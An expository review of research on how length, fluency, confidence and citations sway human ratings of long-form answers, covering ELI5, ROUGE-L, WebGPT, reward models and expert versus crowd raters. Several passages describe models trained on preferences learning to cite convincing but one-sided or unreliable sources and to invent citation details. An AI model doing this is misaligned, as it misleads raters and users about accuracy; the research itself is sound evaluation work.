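# How length, fluency, confidence and citations sway human ratings of long-form answers

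## What is a long-form answer, and how do people rate one?

Long-form question answering (LFQA) is the task of answering an open question with a paragraph or more of explanation. Chatbots and AI search tools do this constantly. Their developers evaluate the answers largely by asking people which ones are better, and they use these judgments to train new models. Raters can immediately see how long an answer is, how smoothly it reads, how confident it sounds and whether it cites anything, but they need time or knowledge of the subject to find out whether its claims are true. Researchers have therefore tested how much the ratings depend on an answer's content and how much they depend on its appearance.

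Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used a definition close to the one above in *WebGPT*, where they trained a language model to search the web and write a paragraph with references. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) used a stricter one in *LFQA-HP-1M* because they had to pick the long-form questions out of about 900,000 prompts. Their questions must express a single need for information and call for several sentences of explanation grounded in facts or reasoning. They excluded requests for personal advice, opinions, recommendations, poems or code alone, which leaves questions whose answers can be false regardless of the rater's tastes.

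In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) showed a domain expert, someone with training or work experience in the subject, two answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head but keep the hair at the sides. A language model's answer named sensitivity to a hormone and exposure to the sun. A Reddit user's answer gave a single hypothesis about a tightening band of tissue across the scalp. The expert chose the model's answer because it covered two causes, and added that both answers had missed a third, genetics.

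An answer key listing the hormone and the genes would catch a gross error, but it could not settle whether outlining two causes is better than explaining one well, since that depends on what the person asking wants to know. Comparing the wording with a model answer does not help much either, because a bad answer may share more words with it than a good one does. Xu and colleagues tried 12 automatic measures and found that none reliably matched human judgments of overall quality, so researchers still rely on people to rate answers.

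A *surface feature* is anything raters can see without knowing whether an answer's claims are true, such as its length, layout, fluency, tone or number of citations. Factuality (whether the claims are true) and completeness (whether the answer covers everything the question needs) are harder to judge. Rewarding a surface feature such as clarity is reasonable, because a reader who cannot follow an explanation gets nothing from it. The worry is that raters rely on clarity, length or confidence instead of checking the answer.

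### The rating tasks

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type any prompt, read replies from two unnamed language models side by side, and vote for one reply, a tie, or "both are bad". The designers chose comparisons because they thought they were unlikely to get so many different people to apply the same grading standard.

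Nakano and colleagues asked much more of their paid raters, most of whom had a university degree and who spent about ten minutes on each pair of answers. The full procedure was compulsory for about one comparison in ten. Raters judged how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the two answers for unsupported material and coherence. They then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Even these raters did not have to establish whether a claim was true, because independent research would have been difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge.

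In a second format, raters score each answer on its own. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers (raters hired online who need no knowledge of the subject) grade texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Absolute scores can show that two answers are both poor, which a forced choice between them cannot. Their weakness is that raters' standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. People became harder to please. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. But their preferences between the two models held steady in 2024, when the data were densest, with no trend in the stronger model's share of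 the votes that picked a winner.

Aspect-wise rating divides the overall judgment into separate ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Hosking and colleagues had a second group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error as present or absent, including factual errors, repetition and irrelevance. Raters don't fully separate these aspects, however. The study's attention check used texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression affects how raters mark every type of error.

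### From votes to scores

A pile of pairwise votes becomes a ranking through a formula that Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised for chess players. Each model, or each type of answer, has a rating $R$, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%. In the original procedure, each model's rating changes by $K(S - E)$ after every match, where $S$ is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), $E$ is the chance that the formula gave beforehand, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K = 32$, the value Wu and Aji used, if one model beats another when both are rated 1000, the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. The final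 ratings depend somewhat on the order of the matches, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

The Bradley–Terry model expresses the same relation with natural exponents:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the strength of each model. Multiplying $\xi$ by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, turns it into Elo points, so the two formulas differ only in their units. In practice, though, they are fitted differently. A Bradley–Terry fit is a logistic regression on all the votes at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. Chiang and colleagues moved Chatbot Arena from Elo to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers about scientific literature, counts half of the tied votes as wins for one side and half as wins for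 the other.

Either way, a score summarises whom the raters preferred. A model that writes pleasing falsehoods can earn a high one.

### From votes to a trained model

Developers also use these votes, called *preference data*, to train language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) popularized one way to do this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors first wrote example answers, which the language model learned to imitate. Then they ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how much the raters would like the answer. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring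 answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues state that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their 40 or so contractors and the researchers themselves.

The reward model is Bradley–Terry again, with a strength for each answer instead of each competitor. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training minimises

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)}}$$

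where $r$ is the reward model's number. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's number rises above the other's. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the procedure needs no absolute labels, only pairs in the right order. Nor does truth appear anywhere in the formula: if raters preferred a confident false answer, training pushes its number up.

Developers can also use the reward model to choose among answers, without further training. Nakano and colleagues' best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons, using only the raters' final verdict on each, reduced to better, worse or equal. Adding some of the raters' detailed judgments as extra training signals did not significantly improve the model's predictions.

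*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one component of this stage of training, alongside imitation of examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last of these suits tasks whose results can be checked, as in mathematics. Long explanations can seldom be checked this way, so human preference remains important for them.

### Agreement between raters

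If two raters judge the same pairs, how often should they agree before anyone trusts them? The raw percentage flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ the chance agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs, and each picks answer A half the time. By chance both would pick A in a quarter of the pairs and both would pick B in another quarter, so $p_c$ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The raters have covered 40% of the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement. Nakano and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45.

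Kappa falls when nearly all the labels are the same, even when raters agree just as often. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%. But almost every verdict was "fit", so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that "fit" and "unfit" were about equally common, still with 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. This matters especially for error marking, because most answers lack most kinds of error.

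One remedy is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 0.5. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On one lopsided item they agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88, so a kappa from one study can't be compared directly with an AC1 from another. Hosking and colleagues used AC1 for their error marks and found 0.94 for refusals to answer, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors.

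High agreement is also no proof of accuracy. Two raters who both fall for a confident tone agree with each other perfectly well.

### What would show that raters rely on the surface?

Much of the evidence comes from statistical associations in existing ratings. Jahan and colleagues used automatic tools to score the answers in a sample of 5,074 rated pairs on nine aspects, then fitted a regression to see which score differences were associated with raters preferring an answer. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality 0.05. The model correctly predicted about 68% of the verdicts on pairs that weren't used to fit it.

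The low weight on factuality has several possible explanations. Raters may care little about truth. The fact-checking tool may be noisy, which would shrink the weight. In many pairs, both answers may have been about equally accurate, leaving raters little difference to respond to. Or well-organised answers may also tend to be the true ones, so that the weight on coherence includes part of the effect of factuality. Statistical controls help to a degree. *SciArena*, for example, adds features such as length to its Bradley–Terry regression to separate their effect from the strength of the models. But controls cannot remove a difference that nobody measured, such as the extra substance a longer answer may contain. Cause is also unclear in the correlation of 0.68 that Hosking and colleagues report between how assertive a text seemed and how good raters thought it was. Assertiveness may raise the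 score, or good answers may come across as assertive. Associations like these show that a pattern exists in real ratings, often on a large scale, but not what causes it.

If an experiment changes only the tone or layout of an answer and keeps its claims the same, then the tone or layout caused any change in ratings. Keeping the claims the same is hard. Hosking and colleagues varied tone by giving a model hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way, then checked a subset of 300 texts for errors themselves. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and, by the researchers' count, contained fewer factual errors than texts written without such an instruction, yet crowdworkers marked more errors in them. Without that count, no one could have known whether the raters were biased or the texts really had become less accurate. Such an experiment still doesn't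 show whether raters ignore truth, since a person can be swayed by tone and also catch a false claim. The size of the effect also depends on how strongly the experimenters altered the style, which may be more than ordinary answers ever differ.

To learn whether raters respond to accuracy, researchers have to vary an answer's accuracy while keeping surface features such as length and tone the same. They do this through *error injection*, which means adding known mistakes to answers and checking whether those answers lose votes. If the answers do not lose votes, raters either missed the mistakes or noticed them and did not mind. An overall vote cannot distinguish between these explanations, but asking raters to mark errors can. The result also does not show what raters relied on instead, which might be length, tone or a guess.

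Wu and Aji's version used 40 general questions. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote correct answers and answers with minor or major factual errors, and the researchers reviewed and edited them by hand. Because GPT-4 wrote each answer separately, the answers to a question differed in more than accuracy. When the question is about dealing with stress, the correct answer recommends exercise and sleep, while the one with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and an invented blend of flute-playing and yoga. Changing one figure in an otherwise identical answer would isolate the effect of accuracy far better. The design does make it possible to compare the effects of different changes, because Wu and Aji also varied length and the quality of the English, and entered all 12 kinds of answer into the same pool of comparisons. The effects of a factual error and of halving an answer's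 length are therefore both measured in Elo points.

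## What did the ELI5 benchmark reveal about judging long answers?

In 2019 most question-answering datasets had answers of a word or a phrase, which a program could grade by looking for a match. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large dataset of questions that needed a paragraph. The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations simple enough for a small child. One person asked why stale Oreos go soft while stale bread goes hard. The answer was that an Oreo is drier than the air and takes up moisture, whereas bread is moister and loses it.

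The dataset holds about 272,000 questions. Fan and colleagues kept a question if it and at least one of its answers had two more upvotes than downvotes. The answer with the most votes became the reference against which they graded machine-written answers. References average about 130 words. The team also attached excerpts from web pages to each question for models to draw on. They read a sample of 500 questions and judged that 94.5% of the references fully addressed the question. But a reference was only one way of answering, and 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that passed the same vote threshold.

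### Scoring by shared words

For grading, the team borrowed ROUGE-L, a measure common in research on summarisation. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words, and the reference and the machine's answer have $m$ and $n$ words, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference is "bread is moister than air so it dries out". The false sentence "bread is drier than air so it dries out" shares eight of its nine words and scores 89. The true sentence "a loaf loses water to the air and goes hard" shares only "air" and scores 11.

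Fan and colleagues knew that good answers could differ widely, but still thought the score useful for ranking similar systems. They warned that it couldn't rank a system that writes its own sentences against one that copies sentences from web pages, and their own results support this. The best system that wrote its own sentences scored 23.1, against 17.5 for the best that copied. But when they checked answers against the web excerpts, they found 40% of the copied answers accurate and only 19% of the written ones.

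Crowdworkers preferred the written answers too, in 57% of comparisons. They may have done so because those answers were more relevant, not because raters were drawn to fluent falsehoods. The researchers found 84% of the written answers relevant to the question, against 68% of the copied ones, which sometimes strung together unrelated sentences. A simpler language model also outscored the copying system on ROUGE-L, but crowdworkers judged its answers worse than each other system's in at least 91% of comparisons. They preferred the human reference answers to each system's at least 85.5% of the time.

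The crowdworkers who judged whether answers were correct did not see the web excerpts. In a trial version that let them reply "I don't know", they did so only about 8% of the time. That suggests overconfidence, since the questions covered many fields, including biology, engineering and economics. Still, many machine answers in 2019 were bad enough that people could reject them without knowing the subject.

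### The system that ignored its documents

By 2021 ELI5 was part of KILT, a public leaderboard for systems that look things up before answering. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) describe a system that took first place. It searched Wikipedia for the seven most relevant paragraphs, then used a language model to read them and write the answer. The model had been trained first on about 28,000 old books and then on ELI5. The system scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L, against 20.6 for the best earlier entry.

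The researchers then gave the language model random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of relevant ones. On validation questions held back from training, ROUGE-L barely changed, going from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers who compared the two kinds of answer also showed little overall preference. They made the comparison at two settings for how freely the model varied its choice of words. At the more cautious setting, they preferred the answer based on relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and the one based on random paragraphs 33% of the time, with 27% ties. At the freer setting, they preferred the answers based on random paragraphs by 37% to 31%. Across both settings, they chose the relevant paragraphs' answers 130 times and the random paragraphs' answers 127 times, with 105 ties.

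The system could do so well without using its documents partly because it had been trained on answers to nearly the same questions as many of those used to evaluate it. Fan and colleagues had tried to keep near-duplicates of the training questions out of the test questions by comparing their wording, but this could miss questions that asked the same thing in different words. Krishna and colleagues had crowdworkers compare each of 300 validation questions with the most similar training questions. At least 81% had a paraphrase in the training set, and all had a training question on the same topic. Agreement among the crowdworkers was modest, with a kappa of 0.29, though the researchers checked the labels by hand.

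The other problem was the score. Krishna and colleagues scored several texts that made no attempt to answer the question, as well as human answers. The scores below are for the validation questions. RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that look up documents.

| Text graded | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question itself, repeated five times | 20.0 |
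| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Best-scoring answer to a similar training question | 28.5 |

An answer that only repeated the question five times scored higher than two real systems. The winning system scored higher than human answers, which were graded against other human answers to the same question. The last row is a ceiling that no system could achieve, because the researchers chose which answer to copy by looking at its score.

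Longer answers also scored higher. When Krishna and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each of their system's answers, the score fell from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating that tenth until it was as long as the full answer raised the score only to 18.2, so repetition alone added little. But a longer answer has more chances to share words with the reference, whether or not the extra sentences are true.

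### What the raters could and could not tell

The two answers may have been about equally good, in which case raters were right to split almost evenly. Nobody had established that either was better, so the near-tie doesn't prove that raters can't tell an informed answer from an uninformed one. The same model wrote both, and it seems to have made little use of what it read. About 34% of the nouns and numbers in its answers also appeared in the relevant paragraphs but not in the question. When the model had read random paragraphs instead, the figure was still 32%.

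The result may also be specific to that generation of models. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on larger models that had not been trained specifically on ELI5. Relevant documents changed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 considerably more than random documents did. They suspect that the 2021 model had rarely been given useful documents during training and had memorised answers instead. This comparison used automatic measures of the text, so it doesn't show whether raters would have preferred the answers based on relevant documents.

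Krishna and colleagues' volunteers also responded to quality. When shown the system's answer beside the longest human answer, they preferred the human one by 68% to 14% in the cautious setting and by 72% to 17% in the freer setting. ROUGE-L had wrongly scored the cautious system above the human answers.

Asked which answer was more factually correct and sensible, the volunteers chose the human one by 76% to 2% and by 72% to 6%. They were nearly as one-sided about coherence, at 71% to 7% and 61% to 13%. The machine answers had conspicuous faults. One, on why boats are white, began sensibly with the cost of paint and ease of cleaning, then moved on to pirates and twice announced that there were many other reasons. In interviews afterwards, the volunteers said that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually wandered off the topic. A reader can notice that without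 knowing anything about boats, so the votes don't show whether the same people would have caught a single false sentence in an answer that stayed on its subject.

The volunteers' preferences depended on what they were judging. When they compared the system's two settings, they found the freer answers more coherent, by 50% to 27%, but leaned towards the cautious ones as better answers to the question, by 41% to 30%.

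The interviews are more direct evidence of a weakness. Most of the 20 volunteers were graduate students in computer science, but the questions covered history, politics, biology and many other subjects. The volunteers said they often didn't know the topic well enough to assess whether an answer was correct. They could consult Wikipedia, but thought domain experts would be better judges. The answers' length also made them hard to judge. A pair took about two minutes on average, and many pairs required real concentration, especially when part of an answer was right and the rest contradicted or repeated it. The volunteers described these difficulties, but there is no count of the mistakes that resulted. Krishna and colleagues still concluded that human evaluation was necessary, and asked for simpler rating tasks.

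### WebGPT gives raters the documents

Nakano and colleagues, at OpenAI, said they relied on human comparisons because ROUGE-L had failed. Their WebGPT system answered ELI5 questions and quoted passages from web pages, which raters saw beside the answers. The raters judged whether claims were supported, not whether they were true, so they no longer had to know, for example, whether bread is moister than air, as long as a trustworthy page backed the claim.

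The instructions also told raters what should count most in the final verdict. Unsupported information came first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information. Coherence and citation errors came fourth, and irrelevant material came last, except in extreme cases. Under this order, a clumsy answer with good support should beat a smooth one with an unsupported claim. But the order was only a rough guide, and raters were to use their best judgment.

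Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, gave them a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. Five of them supplied about half of the data. The contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. Even with more documents and more time, their overall verdicts were far from unanimous.

Raters preferred answers from WebGPT's best version 56% of the time over answers by people who had used the same browser, and 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answer. These figures count a tie as half a win. By the same measure, Krishna and colleagues' system had scored 23% against human answers from Reddit.

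The 69% is more striking than the 56%, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy. Reddit answers seldom cite anything, so the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and passages to make the comparison fair. They hired new contractors who did not know the detailed criteria, and gave them short instructions to compare accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. The contractors were supposed to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them, but like the 2021 volunteers, they had two long answers and no sources beside them. They may also have been able to tell WebGPT's answers from Reddit's by their style. Some of the Reddit answers were written with little effort, and some contained links that the raters were told not to open. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful, because both answers had references and a similar style. But that figure is also biased, because the reward model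 that selected WebGPT's answers had learned from verdicts under the same criteria, while the human writers had no such help in matching the raters' preferences.

A claim can be false even when a cited source makes it easier to check. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time. One question was whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and quoted an unreliable web page in support. Raters are supposed to mark down such a source, so someone has to decide which sources are reliable. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI listed this among several difficult judgment calls, along with deciding which claims are too obvious to need support.

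Even a reliable source can mislead if the model leaves out opposing evidence. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, and they expected this problem to worsen as models became more capable. They didn't directly measure how often WebGPT invented things in its long answers, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. Its false statements were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining passages, which a rater can catch only by comparing the wording closely. Citations also made the answers look more authoritative. Xu and colleagues later objected that people without expertise can't be expected to understand the documents thoroughly or judge their relevance, and found that such raters gave different reasons for their choices than experts did.

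In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to make checking easier still. They trained a model called GopherCite to attach a word-for-word quotation to its answer. Raters judged separately whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On a filtered set of ELI5 questions, 67% of the answers passed both tests. The figure rose to 80% when the model declined to answer the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest. The training data came only from raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons, so the ratings partly reproduce the researchers' own standards. Menick and colleagues also warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

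### Leaving word overlap behind

The next benchmarks changed how answers were scored before they changed the questions. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) kept ELI5 but used a language model to extract three short claims from each reference answer, and a second model to check whether a new answer contained them. Copying the top search result as the whole answer scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, close to ChatGPT's 20.6, but only 3.0 on the new measure, claim recall, against ChatGPT's 12.0. Giving ChatGPT better passages raised its claim recall to 21.3 but its ROUGE-L only to 21.2.

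Claim recall has limits too. The second model's judgments matched a person's on 80% of the 120 claims checked. The claims also come from one Reddit answer, so a correct explanation with a different cause of baldness or traffic jams gets no credit.

ELI5's age was another reason to look for new questions, since by 2023 a large language model might have read the whole dataset during training. Xu and colleagues therefore collected questions posted on Reddit after their model's training data ended. Other researchers moved away from Reddit answers as the standard. *ResearchQA* (2025) takes both its questions and its grading criteria from survey articles in 75 academic fields. In *ExpertLongBench* (2025), experts wrote a checklist for each type of task. Jahan and colleagues used no reference answers and built their dataset from people's preferences between pairs of answers.

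Researchers still use ELI5. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) reports claim recall on its questions, and *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses more than 10,000 of them for training. Some evaluations also still measure word overlap. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a shared task that graded answers with a version of ROUGE-L that divides the length of the shared sequence by the length of the reference alone. The organisers chose this version to avoid penalising long answers, and under it, adding words to an answer can never lower its score.

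## What do domain experts check that other raters do not?

The volunteers in Krishna and colleagues' study thought domain experts would judge long answers better than they could. Xu and colleagues hired 13 such experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and had worked in it. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial, but the work demanded so much time and attention that only 13 both qualified and agreed to continue.

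Each expert judged 20 pairs of answers from one field and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, compared with about two minutes for the volunteers. Each field had one to three experts, who together made 260 judgments on 140 pairs. In 75 of the pairs, one answer came from a popular Reddit post and the other from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In the other 65, both answers came from Reddit, and one had more upvotes. For each pair, the experts picked the better answer, said whether the choice was hard, and explained their choice in a paragraph.

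The experts preferred the model's answer 62% of the time on average across the fields. They did so 90% of the time in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the questions were more complicated and the Reddit answers much longer. When both answers came from Reddit, the experts preferred the one with more upvotes only 62% of the time. Upvotes, which ELI5 had used to pick its reference answers, are therefore a weak guide to expert preferences.

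### The reasons raters gave

Xu and colleagues then read 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 comments by WebGPT's raters, whom they treat as crowdworkers. They noted which of nine qualities each writer mentioned and which had decided the choice. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 of their 50 justifications, and crowdworkers mentioned it in 20 of their 50 comments. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the crowdworkers' comments. Conciseness and specific detail decided the crowdworkers' choices far more often than the experts'. Ease of understanding decided the choice equally often in both groups, and more often than any other quality.

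One of the questions was whether the body absorbs all blood clots, how it does so, and whether location matters. A Reddit user with a clotting disorder replied that blood dissolves clots over time, and that they took blood thinners to speed this up. The expert objected that blood thinners cannot break down clots. A rater who doesn't know what the drugs do can easily miss this mistake, because doctors do prescribe them for clots, to stop them from forming or growing, and the writer was speaking from experience.

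A crowdworker comparing two WebGPT answers about chemical bonds caught a mistake by carefully reading the quoted source passages. One answer called pi bonds the weakest kind, but its sources only called them weaker than sigma bonds. The rater didn't need to know chemistry to notice this, but the method works only for claims that come with a source.

Knowledge of the subject also helps a rater notice what is missing. The expert objected that both answers about baldness left out genetics, which the expert held responsible for about 95% of cases. Nothing in either answer would have prompted that objection. The expert found it difficult to choose between the answers, and the choice of GPT-3's is open to question. The expert chose it because it covered two causes, but the Reddit answer also mentioned one of them, the hormone, as part of its theory about tight tissue. The other cause, sun exposure,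 is doubtful, since hair that surgeons move from the sides of the head to the top usually keeps growing there. An answer can seem more complete because it lists an extra cause that is probably wrong.

Crowdworkers sometimes counted detail against an answer and sometimes in its favor. One rejected an answer as "overly detailed" and praised the other as much more concise. Another, judging answers on why the solar system is flat, found the shorter one simplistic and preferred the longer one as useful, interesting and detailed. This crowdworker did not comment on whether the details were correct. The longer answer attributed the tilt of Pluto's orbit to its low gravity, but a planet's own gravity does not determine the tilt of its orbit.

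The comparison between the two groups is uneven because they judged different questions and different systems, and only WebGPT's answers came with references. Xu and colleagues also gave the experts a list of points to cover, including whether each answer contained false information, with a quotation and an explanation, and whether it dealt with every part of the question. The experts' justifications averaged 174 words, while the crowdworkers' optional comments averaged 46. WebGPT's raters had often already marked elsewhere on their form how well each claim was supported, so they had less reason to mention it in their comments. Part of the difference may therefore come from what each group was asked to write.

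The samples are also small. The gap of 36 to 20 on factuality is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 12 to 6 could easily be. And the reasons experts give may not be their real ones. An expert might prefer an answer because it reads smoothly, then find an error in the other when required to give a reason.

### Marking the errors themselves

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts to highlight the faulty passages in each answer. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, has 698 questions from the same seven fields, each with one answer from Reddit and one from GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 to write about as many words as the Reddit user, so the answers differed in length much less than in ordinary comparisons. Three experts per field, all with degrees in it, marked about 1,800 passages with five labels: a false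 assumption in the question, a false claim, irrelevant material, missing information, and an unhelpful example, analogy or link. The experts also explained each mark and chose the answer they preferred.

Experts scored both the human and the machine answers high on factuality and relevance, but lower on completeness and on references, a category that includes examples and analogies. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links, while people digressed. So when experts read closely, they complained less about false statements than about omissions and poor examples.

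However, whether an answer seems incomplete depends partly on how much the rater expects. One answer correctly explained that electric heaters turn all the power they consume into heat, but an expert marked it as incomplete because it didn't describe the mechanism. The forum's explanations are meant for laypeople and averaged about 100 words in this dataset, so a specialist can nearly always think of something to add.

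The label for false assumptions marks errors in the question that raters without expertise may also believe. About 40% of the questions in technology and economics contained a misconception. One person asked how prisoners become so muscular on terrible food, and an expert objected that not every prison serves terrible food. A rater who accepts the premise will check only whether the answer explains how prisoners build muscle.

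The experts preferred GPT-4's answer in 81% of pairs, ranging from 67% in physics to 91% in history. Xu and colleagues' experts had chosen the model's answer in history only 24% of the time, but that model was GPT-3, which is weaker, and the human answers were much longer than the model's, which was no longer the case with GPT-4. Because both the model and the difference in length changed, we can't tell how much each contributed.

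It is also unclear how far the marked errors explain the experts' preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues report that GPT-4 had the better overall score in every field, but that score includes the experts' preference, so it isn't independent evidence. They suspect that GPT-4's fluency and persuasiveness also helped, but did not test this. When explaining their preferences, the experts often mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding, which none of the five labels covers, so a count of errors alone would miss part of what they valued.

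### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Few people can check an answer about a scientific paper better than the scientist who wrote the paper. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists write questions about their own papers. A fairly small open model then answered the questions from the papers' text. Two scientists on the research team supplied the first 68 questions. The team used the comments on the answers to identify 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, invented content, omissions, misread questions, failures to combine information, formatting problems and system failures.

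A model developer on the team labelled the same answers. Of the 49 different labels first used, 20 were used by both the scientists and the developer, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. One answer described how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using it. The developer noted that crucial information was missing, and the scientist identified it as the main early test, from which the engineers had drawn most of their lessons about improving the equipment.

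Martin-Boyle and colleagues then observed ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, as they read answers about three of their own papers and thought aloud. Many had designed their questions as tests. One combined an easy part with a very hard one, and another wrote misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with them. All ten compared the answers with the papers. They were exacting about numbers, tables and equations, and considered whether they could use the answers in their work. Most preferred a system that admitted what it didn't know. They also reconsidered their judgments when they thought a question's wording might have caused a poor answer.

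This kind of reading exposed errors that would sound convincing to most people. Asked what a diffractive optic is, the system listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion as the processes by which it changes light. All of these are real optical processes, but a diffractive optic works by diffraction. Another answer was supposed to explain how such optics are made, but described their properties and uses instead. The scientist said none of it was wrong, but it did not answer the question.

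Even these readers mostly missed invented citation details, such as a wrong author, journal or page number. Only one of the ten noticed them without prompting, although all ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers and eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point. When the researchers gave them a checklist of 34 questions based on the error patterns, eight found invented citation details. Everyone used the checklist second, so a second reading may have helped. But the checklist did not bring a similar increase for invented terms or invented numbers, each of which only one scientist had noticed at first. The scientists therefore probably had not been looking at the citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know that models often invent these details, and that checking them was tedious in a session with limited time.

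The study had no raters from outside the field, so it can't show how many of the errors they would have missed. The scientists also knew the papers far better than an ordinary expert would. Someone with a physics degree could correct the answer about diffraction, but probably wouldn't know which microphone test came first.

### Patients and doctors on the same answers

Medical studies provide a more direct comparison, because experts and other raters sometimes rate the same texts. For *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 263 questions and answers from a Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, written mostly by specialists. They collected ChatGPT's answers to the same questions in September 2023. Three specialists and three patients chose between the handbook's answers and ChatGPT's, and scored each from 1 to 5 on several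 qualities, without knowing which was which.

The six raters together chose ChatGPT's answer 48% of the time. Specialists and patients both found its answers more complete, but the specialists rated the handbook's answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the patients' lack of professional knowledge and to how convincingly chatbots present errors. One specialist called ChatGPT's answers superficial and said they showed little understanding of how well drugs work or when to monitor them.

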